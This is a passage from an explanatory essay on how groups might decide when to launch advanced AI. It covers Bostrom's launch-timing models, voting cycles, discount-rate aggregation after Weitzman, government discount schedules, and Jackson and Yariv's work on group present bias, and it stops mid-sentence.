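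Someone must then measure the risk. Bostrom models this with a system whose initial catastrophe probability could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, developers launch early after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures, which does better than the best fixed pause. But these tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. The three voters' median threshold is 15 percent, so they could still be unsure after testing whether the system met it.

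### Two decisions at once and preferences with two peaks

The median voter theorem applies when the options lie along a single line. Bostrom's fuller model has two dimensions, the time developers take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and the pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. Progress might be very fast for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate for several more years and then very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He also describes a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which it can be worth building the system sooner to reach this productive period, then pausing before deployment.

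Suppose three people must choose the length of a slowdown in AI development and the length of a pause afterwards. Ana wants neither. Ben wants a ten-year slowdown and no pause. Cleo wants no slowdown and a ten-year pause. Each person prefers plans that are closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph with the two lengths as its axes.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
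| No slowdown, no pause | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5-year slowdown, 5-year pause | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 4-year slowdown, no pause | 4 | 6 | 10.8 |

If they vote on each question separately, "no slowdown" wins with the votes of Ana and Cleo, and "no pause" wins with the votes of Ana and Ben. But Ben and Cleo both prefer a compromise, a five-year slowdown and a five-year pause, to having neither. Ana and Ben prefer a four-year slowdown without a pause to the compromise, and Ana and Cleo prefer no slowdown and no pause to the four-year slowdown. Majority votes can therefore lead back to where they started, even though each person's preferences are single-peaked on each question. If the group stops after a fixed number of votes, whoever sets the order may determine the result.

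Cycles can also arise over a single date if a burst of safety progress comes later rather than at the start, because someone might want to launch either well before the burst or just after it, but not in between. Bostrom's schedule does not cause cycles when every year of life counts equally, because progress only slows after the initial burst. Slower progress raises each person's risk threshold while the risk keeps falling, so the risk falls below the threshold only once.

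Suppose some people expect a research breakthrough that will cut the risk by 70 percent in the sixth year, with the usual 10 percent cut in each of the other years. The initial risk is again 50 percent and everyone discounts at 3 percent. The table gives the discounted years that each voter expects.

| Voter | Launch now | Launch after 3 years | Launch after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years left, expects the breakthrough | 16.3 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
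| 10 years left, does not expect it | 16.3 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| 40 years left, expects it | 16.3 | 20.3 | 26.4 |

The first voter's preferences have two peaks, one for launching almost immediately and one for launching around year 6. Launching after three years beats launching now, launching after six years beats launching after three, and launching now beats launching after six, each by two votes to one.

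The cycle depends on the voters' disagreement about the breakthrough. If all three expected it and differed only in life expectancy, there would be no cycle, even though the first voter's preferences would still have two peaks. In Bostrom's model, when one person prefers the earlier of two dates, everyone with less time left does too, so the voter with the middle life expectancy is always on the winning side. A majority vote can therefore settle differences in age alone more easily than differences in belief.

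### When impatience brings the launch forward

In the basic model, a higher discount rate always delays the launch, because it shrinks the distant gains far more than the value of the next few years of life. For a person with 40 years left, an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 10.4 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, 11.3 years at 3 percent and 12.5 years at 5 percent.

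The order reverses if a year of life after the launch is twice as good as a year before it. The waits are then 7.7, 6.7 and 5.7 years, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life.

The point at which the effect changes direction follows from Bostrom's formula. Let q₀ be the quality of a year before the launch and q₁ the quality of a year after it. The risk threshold becomes

p* = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)] / (m₀ + ρ + r)

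Raising ρ increases both the top and the bottom of this fraction. Differentiating with respect to ρ shows that the threshold rises, and the launch comes sooner, when

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

This condition includes a person's mortality but not the discount rate, so a change in the rate can push members of the same group in opposite directions. The following dates assume that life after the launch is 1.5 times as good as life before it.

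| Remaining life expectancy | Quality ratio at which the effect reverses | Favourite date at a 1% discount rate | Favourite date at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.94 | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 40 years | 1.23 | 8.8 years | 7.4 years |
| 60 years | 1.15 | 11.6 years | 9.1 years |

If this group used a discount rate of 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the oldest member would want a slightly later launch and the other two would want an earlier one. The median date would be more than a year earlier. Whether the higher rate is cautious or reckless depends on how good life after the launch would be.

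Even a very large improvement in quality does not always justify an immediate launch. As q₁ grows, the threshold approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), which is 34 percent for someone with 40 years left at a 3 percent discount rate. If the initial risk is 50 percent, this person should wait at least 3.6 years however large the improvement, because waiting makes them more likely to receive it.

Risk attitude also affects the date. From health studies, Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 for the utility of discounted years of life, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35. For the person who expects life to become twice as good and discounts at 3 percent, this lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, or to between 7.7 and 9.0 years across the range. (Jones's much higher curvatures of 1 to 3 describe attitudes to consumption, so they are not comparable.)

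### Extra weight for the worst off

The sum of discounted years gives a year the same weight whoever receives it. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want one. If the planner for the three voters counts each of the oldest voter's years twice, the best launch date moves from 8.2 to 5.8 years, and the probability of catastrophe at launch rises from 21 to 27 percent.

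People in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations and young people can wait longer. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap is much smaller when measured by the remaining years of people now alive, but Bostrom points out that it does not disappear.

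The argument also depends on whether the worse off are people with few years left, which gives the old extra weight, or people who have lived few years so far, which gives it to the young. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. Two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

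Bostrom finds total lifespan a more plausible measure, because it gives these two equal claims. In rich countries, the people with the shortest expected total lifespans may be those now around 80. They missed the medical progress that today's children will enjoy, but have not outlived the average by much. Counting total lifespan would therefore shift weight from the young to the old and favour an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the effect unclear.

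The strongest case for a later launch is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. A successful launch is then worth less, because much of its value came from very long lives. The young have the most at stake, since a failed launch could deny them the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Doubling the youngest voter's weight alone moves the best date from 8.2 to 9.9 years. The full cup view would delay it further, because it also reduces the value of a successful launch.

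Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He suspects that long lives seem unattractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which he assumes a successful launch would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

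This evidence shows that many very old people value more life, even in poor health, but it doesn't settle how a group should share out risk. Even if a man of 85 loves his life as much as a woman of 20 loves hers, the group may decide that it owes her the chance to reach 85. Bostrom mentions a related view in medical ethics, "fair innings", which gives priority to people who would otherwise miss a normal lifespan. He notes that this standard would presumably rise if it became normal to live to 500.

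### Future people, survivors and consent

These results count only people alive today. Bostrom states this limit and leaves future generations to later work. Giving those generations even a little weight can change the answer a great deal. If the voter with 40 years left would give up a tenth of their discounted years to make human survival more likely, they could wait about 29 years instead of 11.3, and the catastrophe probability at launch would fall from 15 to about 2 percent. This change in date is larger than the gap between the oldest and youngest voters' preferred dates.

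Bostrom has told critics that he does not consider this perspective correct on its own. He thinks it could be one part of a broader moral view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories bargain. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Critics answer that someone can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction, and a voter who gives up a tenth of their years shows how much a modest concern can matter.

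Critics also object to how the model treats survivors. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then scores the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, provided that survivors live equally long in both cases. Jones's planner equates the two in a similar way. Critics argue that almost everyone would find the certain deaths monstrous, and that the gamble is even worse because it may leave nobody to rebuild. Anyone who accepts the gamble for the sake of longer lives should therefore be ready to accept the certain deaths.

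Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure only marks the point at which a launch stops raising life expectancy. He did not mean that such a risk is acceptable, and his later models add considerations missing from the first. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Killing people at random would give everyone the same chance, but it would leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes. This last point is a weak defence of the gamble, because if everyone dies, the outcome is equal only in the sense that nobody is left to be better off.

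The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being when he should consult their preferences. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but he expects old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents to roughly cancel out. Haggstrom points out that this covers only people alive today, and he also cares about those who come later. He thinks, without citing a survey, that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, using the model to justify a launch would mean overruling people for their own supposed good, which he considers unacceptable paternalism.

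Haggstrom also criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody launches. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that the patient in his surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it.

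Requiring the three voters' consent would not by itself prevent a launch. A majority would agree after 11.3 years, at a risk of 15 percent, and all three would agree after 14.8 years, at a risk of 10.5 percent. The oldest voter would lose about 1.4 discounted years by waiting for the last one to agree. But if Haggstrom is right about what people want, a majority would refuse at both dates. If progress cut the remaining risk by 10 percent each year, the risk would take about 37 years to fall from 50 percent to 1 percent.

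## Economists' discount rates turned into one official rate

In Bostrom's model, raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent could move the median launch date by more than a year, so a group that uses the model must first settle on a rate. Governments face the same problem when they weigh a cost today against benefits that arrive generations later. They often turn to economists, who disagree about the rate, and small differences in it have large effects. Freeman and Groom (2014) point out in *Positively gamma discounting* that £1 in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at 1 percent as at 5 percent.

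Economists call the rate that a government applies to public projects the social discount rate. It covers more than pure time preference, because it applies to money, and an extra pound means less to people who are richer. The simplest formula for it, the Ramsey rule, has two parts:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is pure time preference, γ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's model, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and g is 2 percent, the social discount rate is 3 percent.

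### Weitzman's survey and the declining rate

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, emailed economists to ask what real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate governments should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change. The email invited quick replies, using phrases such as "gut feeling" and "off the top of your head". *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) used the answers of 2,160 economists, which ranged from −3 to 27 percent. The mean was 3.96 percent and the median 3 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points.

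Weitzman did not average the rates. He turned each rate into a discount factor for a given year and averaged the factors. If n economists name the rates r₁ to rₙ, the group's discount factor for year t is

D(t) = (e^(−r₁t) + … + e^(−rₙt)) / n

and the effective rate is the single rate that would produce this factor, R(t) = −ln D(t) / t. (The expression e^(−rt) compounds continuously and gives almost the same values as the yearly formula used earlier.)

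Suppose two economists name rates of 1 and 7 percent.

| Years from now | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Effective rate | Factor at a flat 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% | 0.670 |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.122 | 0.432 | 2.8% | 0.301 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% | 0.018 |

Although each economist believes the discount rate is constant, the group's effective rate falls over time. After 100 years, the average of their two discount factors is about ten times the factor at a constant 4 percent, the mean of their two rates.

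The 2,160 answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, so the method is called gamma discounting. Under this distribution, the effective rate for a benefit t years away is R(t) = (α/t) × ln(1 + t/β), where α and β describe the curve's shape. Freeman and Groom fitted the curve to the positive answers and found α = 2.54 and β = 63.08. With these values, the effective rate is 4.0 percent for a benefit one year away, 3.3 percent at 30 years, 2.4 percent at 100 years and 1.3 percent at 400 years.

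These are averages over the whole wait. The rate for comparing one distant year with the next, α/(β + t), falls faster, to 1.6 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 400.

### Why he averaged discount factors

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) had already argued that a government unsure of future interest rates should average discount factors rather than the rates themselves. Suppose a project pays £1,000 in 100 years, and the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. The payment is worth £368 today in one case and 91 pence in the other, so its expected value is £184. A government that averages the rates and discounts at 4 percent gets £18, which is far too low on average.

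The lowest rate comes to dominate the average because compounding shrinks the value of distant payments faster at every higher rate. In the example, the 1 percent case accounts for 65 percent of the average discount factor after 10 years, 86 percent after 30 years and 99.8 percent after 100 years.

If the two rates belong to two people instead of two possible futures, the more patient person has more and more influence over the decision as the time horizon grows. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls the eventual result "a dictatorship of the patient". It says the method is appealing because people with high rates care little about the distant future, so their opinion about it can carry little weight. That is reasonable for someone who does not care what happens in year 100. But an economist might name 7 percent because she thinks the same money would do more good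 in other investments, or because she expects people in year 100 to be much richer than today's poor. Averaging the discount factors gives almost no weight to her view about that year.

The case for averaging discount factors also depends on the date at which the government values projects. If it invests £1 for 100 years, it will have £2.72 at 1 percent or about £1,097 at 7 percent. The average is £550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3 percent. A government that compared projects by their expected value in year 100 would therefore use a rate that rises towards the highest possibility, whereas averaging discount factors gives a declining rate. Economists call this contradiction the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. In 2010 Weitzman and Gollier jointly argued that the contradiction disappears, and the rate declines, if the government gives more weight to futures in which people need the money more.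 But in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (2016), Gollier objects that no standard expected-utility preference supports Weitzman's formula in general.

Evidence for a declining discount rate can come from historical interest rates as well as from opinions. Newell and Pizer's *Discounting the distant future* uses two centuries of US interest rates to estimate how far future rates might drift. In one of its models, the discount rate falls from 4 percent to 2 percent after 100 years and 1 percent after 200. This supports Weitzman's 1998 argument about uncertain interest rates, but it does not show that a group should settle a disagreement about values in the same way.

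### A favourite rate and an acceptable range

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed specialists instead of economists in general. They identified 627 people who had written about discounting in leading economics journals, and 185 of them gave numerical answers. The researchers asked for a recommended rate for public projects that affect future generations and for the separate parts of the Ramsey rule.

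| | Mean | Median | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended social discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 0 to 10% |
| Pure time preference | 1.10% | 0.5% | 0 to 8% |
| Curvature of utility | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.70% | 1.6% | −2 to 5% |
| Lowest acceptable rate | 1.12% | 1% | −3 to 8% |
| Highest acceptable rate | 4.14% | 3.5% | 0 to 20% |

A group could derive several different rates from this survey. The Ramsey rule gives 2.1 percent with the median answers and 3.4 percent with the means. Drupp and colleagues also applied the rule to each expert's own answers, which gave a mean of 3.5 percent. Only 36 experts recommended the rate that their own answers implied. Many of the others said that the simple rule leaves out important factors, such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of natural goods. A group that votes on the rule's inputs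 and then applies it may therefore get a rate that few members would recommend.

In the survey, each expert also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. About 77 percent gave a range that included 2 percent, more than for any other rate, and 92 percent gave a range that overlapped the interval from 1 to 3 percent. Fewer experts accepted the rates on either side of the best-known dispute in climate economics, with 58 percent accepting Nicholas Stern's 1.4 percent and 31 percent accepting William Nordhaus's 4.5 percent.

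Asking for acceptable ranges can produce a different winner from asking for favourites. Consider a panel of five experts.

| Expert | Favourite rate | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0 to 3% |
| B | 1% | 1 to 3% |
| C | 2% | 2% only |
| D | 4% | 3 to 5% |
| E | 5% | 3 to 6% |

The median favourite is 2 percent, which would beat 3 percent by three votes to two if preferences are single-peaked. But only three experts find 2 percent acceptable, while four accept 3 percent, which is nobody's favourite. The median suits a group that wants to follow its majority, and the most widely accepted rate suits one that wants as few members as possible to reject the decision. However, acceptable ranges are easier to manipulate than the median. Expert A could force a tie between the two rates by pretending to accept nothing above 2 percent.

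In the 2018 survey, both methods gave a rate of 2 percent. But 23 percent of the experts did not accept that rate, and some experts' lowest acceptable rate was above others' highest.

Experts may also accept the same rate for different reasons. Nesje and colleagues found broad areas of agreement between economists and philosophers, but the economists mostly stayed within a framework that adds up discounted utility, while the philosophers more often favoured other ethical approaches. As with Ruth and Tom's vote for release, such agreement on one question may not extend to the next.

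### Forecasts or ethical views

Whether a group should average experts' discount factors depends on what the experts' answers mean. Freeman and Groom think Weitzman's question was ambiguous in a crucial way. The words "interest rate" could have led economists to forecast the return on safe investments, while the mention of climate change could have led them to say how much weight future generations deserve.

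If the answers are forecasts, each one contains some error, and combining many of them reduces it. The uncertainty that remains is not the spread of the answers but the much smaller uncertainty about their mean. With n independent and unbiased forecasts that have a standard deviation of σ, Freeman and Groom obtain an effective rate of

R(t) = mean forecast − σ²t / (2n)

For 2,160 forecasts with Weitzman's standard deviation, the rate falls by only 0.002 percentage points over 100 years. Economists read the same papers and share the same mistakes, so their forecasts are not really independent. But even if the 2,160 forecasts contained only as much information as 12 independent ones, the rate for year 400 would still be 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under gamma discounting.

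If the answers are ethical views, asking more people measures the disagreement more accurately but does not reduce it. The group then needs a compromise, such as averaging discount factors. Freeman and Groom mention a model in which experts with different levels of patience trade. Impatient experts buy more consumption now and patient experts buy more later, so the patient experts increasingly determine the price of distant benefits. The model reproduces Weitzman's average only if an expert who is half as impatient is also twice as wealthy. Otherwise, the market gives the experts unequal weights.

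A majority vote would produce a constant rate. At every date, people with higher rates have lower discount factors, so the person with the median rate always has the median factor. The economists Weitzman surveyed would have chosen 3 percent for every horizon. Compared with gamma discounting, that rate roughly halves the value of a benefit in year 100 and divides the value of one in year 300 by about 95.

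How the answers are interpreted has a large effect on policy. Freeman and Groom estimated the damage from one more ton of carbon, in year-2000 dollars. Gamma discounting gives about $15.90, treating the answers as 12 independent forecasts gives $5.30, and a flat 4 percent rate gives $5.70.

Most experts probably gave rates that mixed ethical judgements with forecasts of returns. In the 2018 survey, 80 percent thought that both should influence the rate, with an average weight of 62 percent on ethics. Drupp and colleagues estimate that someone who relied entirely on forecasts would recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than someone who relied entirely on ethics. If a group asks about the two parts separately, it can pool forecasts of growth to reduce error, then vote or bargain over pure time preference.

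### Deciding with several rates at once

A group can also keep all of its members' rates and choose a rule for using them together. Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique proposed three such rules in 2018, which *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) summarises. One takes a weighted average of the members' discount factors, as Weitzman did with equal weights. Another considers a set of possible weights and uses those that give a project the lowest value. The third uses whichever member's discount factors give the project the lowest value.

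Suppose a project costs £10 now and returns £100 in 100 years, and the two members again have rates of 1 and 7 percent. The return is worth £36.80 to one member and 9 pence to the other. The equal-weight average is £18.40, so the group goes ahead. If the group considers giving the patient member anywhere between 40 and 60 percent of the weight, the lowest value is £14.80, so it still goes ahead. Under the third rule, the group values the return at 9 pence and rejects the project.

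When the alternative is to do nothing, the third rule means acting only if the project is worthwhile at every rate in the range. An approved project is then very hard to criticise over the choice of rate, but either member can veto a project. The impatient member blocks spending £10 now to prevent a loss of £100 in 100 years, and the patient member blocks accepting £10 now in return for causing the same loss. The group can't agree on a price for the loss, so it keeps its existing arrangement.

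Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, study a rule that multiplies discount factors instead of adding them. With two members, the group's factor is the square root of the product of theirs. The paper proves that such geometric averages, with fixed positive weights, are the only rules that meet three conditions:

- If every member prefers one dated reward (a single payment on one date) to another, so does the group.
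- The group's comparison of two dates depends only on how members compare those dates.
- The group's plans remain the same if it applies the rule again later.

Weitzman's average fails the last condition because a group that averages different discount factors becomes less patient as a date approaches. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) show this in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*.

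When members have constant discount rates, taking the geometric average of their discount factors gives the group a constant rate equal to the mean of theirs. For rates of 1 and 7 percent, the average is √(e^(−0.01t) × e^(−0.07t)) = e^(−0.04t), so the group discounts at 4 percent. The declining rate that Weitzman found therefore comes from his choice of average, not from disagreement itself.

The geometric average is guaranteed to respect unanimity on single payments, but not on projects with several. Suppose a project pays £3 now, costs £50 after 50 years and pays £100 after 100 years. It is worth £9.46 to the member with the 1 percent rate, who values the last payment, and £1.58 to the member with the 7 percent rate, who mainly values the first. At the group's average rate of 4 percent it is worth −£1.94, so the group would refuse a project that both members want. Chambers and colleagues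 accept this limit and recommend the rule mainly for single payments.

*On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023) studies a planner who must decide when to stop a process on behalf of a group. The planner applies an "attitude function" to each member's expected discounted payoff and then averages the results. The more sharply this function flattens, the more weight impatient members receive. Applying the idea to a single payment in 100 years, with members' discount rates of 1 and 7 percent, gives the following effective rates.

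| Attitude function | Effective rate at 100 years |
|---|---|
| Straight line (Weitzman's average) | 1.7% |
| Square root | 2.3% |
| Logarithm (the geometric average) | 4.0% |
| Extreme case (only the lowest value counts) | 7.0% |

The members' rates are the same in every row, so the planner's attitude to disagreement can matter as much as the members' opinions.

### The rates governments use

Arrow and colleagues distinguish two arguments for declining rates, one based on uncertainty about consumption growth and the other on Weitzman's expected present values. Several European governments have adopted such rates. The UK Treasury introduced a declining schedule in 2003 in the Green Book, its guide to assessing public projects. The rate is 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and 3 percent for years 31 to 75, then falls in steps to 1 percent after 300 years. The 2022 edition kept this schedule.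 A benefit in year 100 is worth about 1.6 times as much under the schedule as at a constant 3.5 percent. Using the schedule, Freeman and Groom put the damage from a ton of carbon at about $10.20, between the results of gamma discounting and a flat 4 percent rate.

The Green Book bases its starting rate on the Ramsey rule. The rate includes 2 percentage points for growing wealth, 0.5 for pure time preference and 1 for the risk that a catastrophe or other upheaval will wipe out a project's benefits or change them unpredictably.

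The United States still used constant discount rates in 2014, when Cropper, Freeman and colleagues asked in *Declining Discount Rates* whether it should follow Britain and France in using declining ones. The White House budget office sets the rates for assessing regulations through Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, it told agencies to calculate costs and benefits at both 3 percent and 7 percent. The lower rate approximated what savers earn, and the higher one approximated the pre-tax return on private investment. Using two rates gives officials a partial test of unanimity, because a regulation whose benefits exceed its costs at both passes whichever rate they choose.

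In November 2023, under President Joe Biden, the office replaced both rates with a default of 2 percent, based on three decades of government bond returns. On 31 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. At constant rates, a benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is worth about $138 million today at 2 percent, $52 million at 3 percent and $1.2 million at 7 percent. Elections can therefore change the official value of distant benefits far more than another survey of experts would.

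### From public projects to a risk for everyone

These rates are designed for small changes to a future that will happen either way. In his 1998 argument, Weitzman assumes that the investment is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff does not depend on how the economy performs. He says a more complicated calculation could relax these assumptions. Releasing a transformative AI system would violate both, because it could determine how rich people become and whether anyone survives.

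Under the Ramsey rule, a pure time preference of 1 percent, a curvature of 2 and growth of 2 percent give a social discount rate of 5 percent. If a successful release raised growth to 10 percent, as in Jones's example, the rate would be 21 percent. Because the rate depends on which future the group chooses, the group can't use it to choose between them. It has to calculate well-being in each future and compare the totals, as Jones's planner does. The utility function then already accounts for growing wealth, so the group still needs only the pure time preference from the official rate.

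Mistakenly using the whole official rate instead of only pure time preference would change the answer. Bostrom's voter has 40 years left to live and faces an initial catastrophe probability of 50 percent, with safety progress of 10 percent a year. At a discount rate of 0.5 percent, the experts' median for pure time preference, this voter would prefer to launch in 9.7 years. At the Green Book's 3.5 percent, the voter would prefer to wait 11.6 years. If safety work made no progress, the same increase in the rate would lower the highest risk the voter would accept for an immediate launch from 81 to 40 percent.

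The Green Book's discount rate includes an allowance for catastrophe. Officials assessing a new railway can reasonably treat the risk of disaster as fixed, since the railway does not affect it. But an AI release or a pause would change that risk, so it belongs among the consequences that the group is comparing. If the group also left the risk in the discount rate, it would count the same danger twice.

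Weitzman's *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (2009) allows for catastrophes in the form of permanent falls in productivity. The possibility of such falls lowers the discount rate for the distant future, because an extra pound would be worth more to the poorer people living then. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to receive the pound. Nor would there be anyone to compensate, which undermines a common defence of market rates, that a society can invest its money elsewhere and use the returns to compensate future people for any damage.

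The length of the loss also matters, because extinction is permanent, while a railway's benefits eventually end. Someone who discounts well-being at a constant rate ρ values one unit a year forever at 1/ρ, which is 100 units at 1 percent and about 14 at 7 percent. Averaging these two values gives 57, whereas using the average rate of 4 percent gives 25. At a rate of zero, the value is infinite. Zero was the most common answer for pure time preference in the 2018 survey, so averaging the experts' discount factors would give an infinite value to humanity's survival and to any permanent benefit from AI. The group could not compare the two without another rule. Using the median of 0.5 percent avoids this problem, and in Jones's simpler model the rate does not affect the result.

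A range of rates can still narrow the choice of date. If people in the position of Bostrom's voter differ only in their pure time preference, from 0.5 to 3.5 percent, each wants to wait between 9.7 and 11.6 years. They can all agree to reject dates outside that range and use the median to choose one within it.

The group would still have to decide whose rates to include. Of the experts in the 2018 survey whose location Drupp and colleagues could identify, 89 worked in Europe, 80 in the Americas and 14 elsewhere. They report the objection that economists have no special expertise in ethics, but reply that specialists have thought about the issues much longer than most people. That is a better reason to ask economists about growth or interest rates than to let them decide how much the rest of the world should value its own future.

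## A committee choosing between sooner and later rewards: the Jackson and Yariv experiment

A group that has settled whose discount rates to count may still fail to keep to its own decisions. It is time-inconsistent if it plans one choice for a future date and prefers another when the date comes, without having learned anything new. This can happen even when every member's own preferences are consistent over time.

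### How steady members make an unsteady group

Suppose Iris and Pablo must decide when to release an AI system. Releasing it now would give each of them 10 units of well-being, and releasing it after another year of safety work would give each of them 13. Iris has a yearly discount factor of 0.5, so a benefit loses half its worth to her with each year of delay. Pablo's is 0.9. They add their discounted values with equal weight and choose the option with the higher total.

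| Option | Worth to Iris today | Worth to Pablo today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 13 in 1 year | 6.5 | 11.7 | 18.2 |
| 10 in 10 years | 0.01 | 3.49 | 3.50 |
| 13 in 11 years | 0.006 | 4.08 | 4.09 |

If the system is ready today, they release it, because 20 is more than 18.2. If it will be ready only in ten years, they plan to spend the extra year on safety, because 4.09 is more than 3.50. But when the tenth year comes, they face the choice in the first two rows and release the system at once.

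Iris always wanted the earlier release and Pablo always wanted to wait, so only their influence changed. Iris cares so little about anything ten years away that her view barely affects the total, and the plan follows Pablo's wishes. When the date arrives, her view counts as much as his.

The group's discount factor is 0.70 for the coming year, 0.81 for the third year and 0.90 for the eleventh. Iris and Pablo wait whenever this factor exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77. The group is impatient about choices close at hand and more patient about the same choices further off, a pattern economists call present bias.

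The example adapts one from Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) about a household with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They prove that adding up members' utilities, with any positive weights, always produces present bias if the members share a utility function but discount at different rates. Weitzman's average of discount factors has the same effect. If the members' yearly factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the group's factor for year t is 1/(1 + t). Economists often use this formula, called hyperbolic discounting, to describe impulsive individuals, so an observer who saw only the group's choices might wrongly conclude that its members were impulsive.

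Averaging members' discount functions doesn't cancel out their impulsiveness either. Anchugina and colleagues consider people who are each more patient about distant choices than about near ones, and who can be ranked by how strongly they show this tendency. The average of their discount functions always shows it more strongly than the least affected member does.

Iris is an extreme case, since her discount factor corresponds to a rate of 100 percent a year. A group whose members had rates of 1 and 7 percent would reverse a plan made ten years ahead only if the extra year of safety work raised the value of the release by between 3.1 and 3.9 percent. For a ten-year pause, the range is wider, from about 31 to 41 percent.

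### What planners did in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people who choose on behalf of a group show the same pattern. Each participant acted as a planner and chose between sequences of rewards for several other participants, who had different discount factors. The choices affected only other people's earnings, so planners had no selfish reason to favour early or late rewards.

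Nobody in the experiment had to wait for money. A delayed payment might not have delayed anyone's spending, because people can borrow or use their savings. Students also might not have known how much they would need the money in a few weeks. And some participants might be time-inconsistent themselves, so real delays would have made it hard to tell whether an inconsistency came from them or from combining their preferences.

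Jackson and Yariv therefore represented three dates with tokens of three colours and assigned each recipient a discount factor. A recipient with a factor of 0.9 earned 1 cent for each blue token, 0.9 cents for each red one and 0.81 cents for each grey one, so 105 blue tokens were worth 105 cents and 160 red tokens were worth 144 cents. In the main sessions, planners saw what each option was worth to each recipient. In comparison sessions, they saw the tokens and discount factors instead. Choices in the two kinds of session were statistically indistinguishable, so arithmetic errors probably do not explain the results.

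About three-quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent. The rest either became less patient about more distant choices or were inconsistent in ways that varied with the situation.

Just under a third of the planners behaved as if they cared only about the total payoff. The others also disliked unequal payoffs, most of them only slightly. They chose an option with a lower total only when the standard deviation of the payoffs was more than three times the difference between the options' averages.

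A dislike of inequality can favour an early release, because people value an immediate benefit equally but impatient people value a delayed one less. If the later release were worth 15 instead of 13, Iris would value it at 7.5 and Pablo at 13.5. Their total of 21 would exceed the early release's 20, but a planner who dislikes inequality might still prefer the early release because it gives each of them 10.

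The experiment shows that people who choose for others tend to add up benefits, sometimes with an allowance for fairness, and rarely side with one member throughout. Adding up benefits this way mathematically produces present bias. The results are weaker evidence about whether a real committee would break a promise, because the planners made separate choices about tokens and did not announce a plan and return to it years later. A committee that had publicly promised a pause might feel bound by it, or might face pressure that the planners did not.

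### The 2015 theorem

Adding up is only one way to combine preferences. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the published version of the working paper, proves that the difficulty is much more general. The theorem concerns a group whose members all live through the same sequence of outcomes. Each member discounts at a constant rate and adds up discounted utility over time, and at least two members have different rates. The group ranks sequences with a smooth utility function of its own, which has to meet two conditions:

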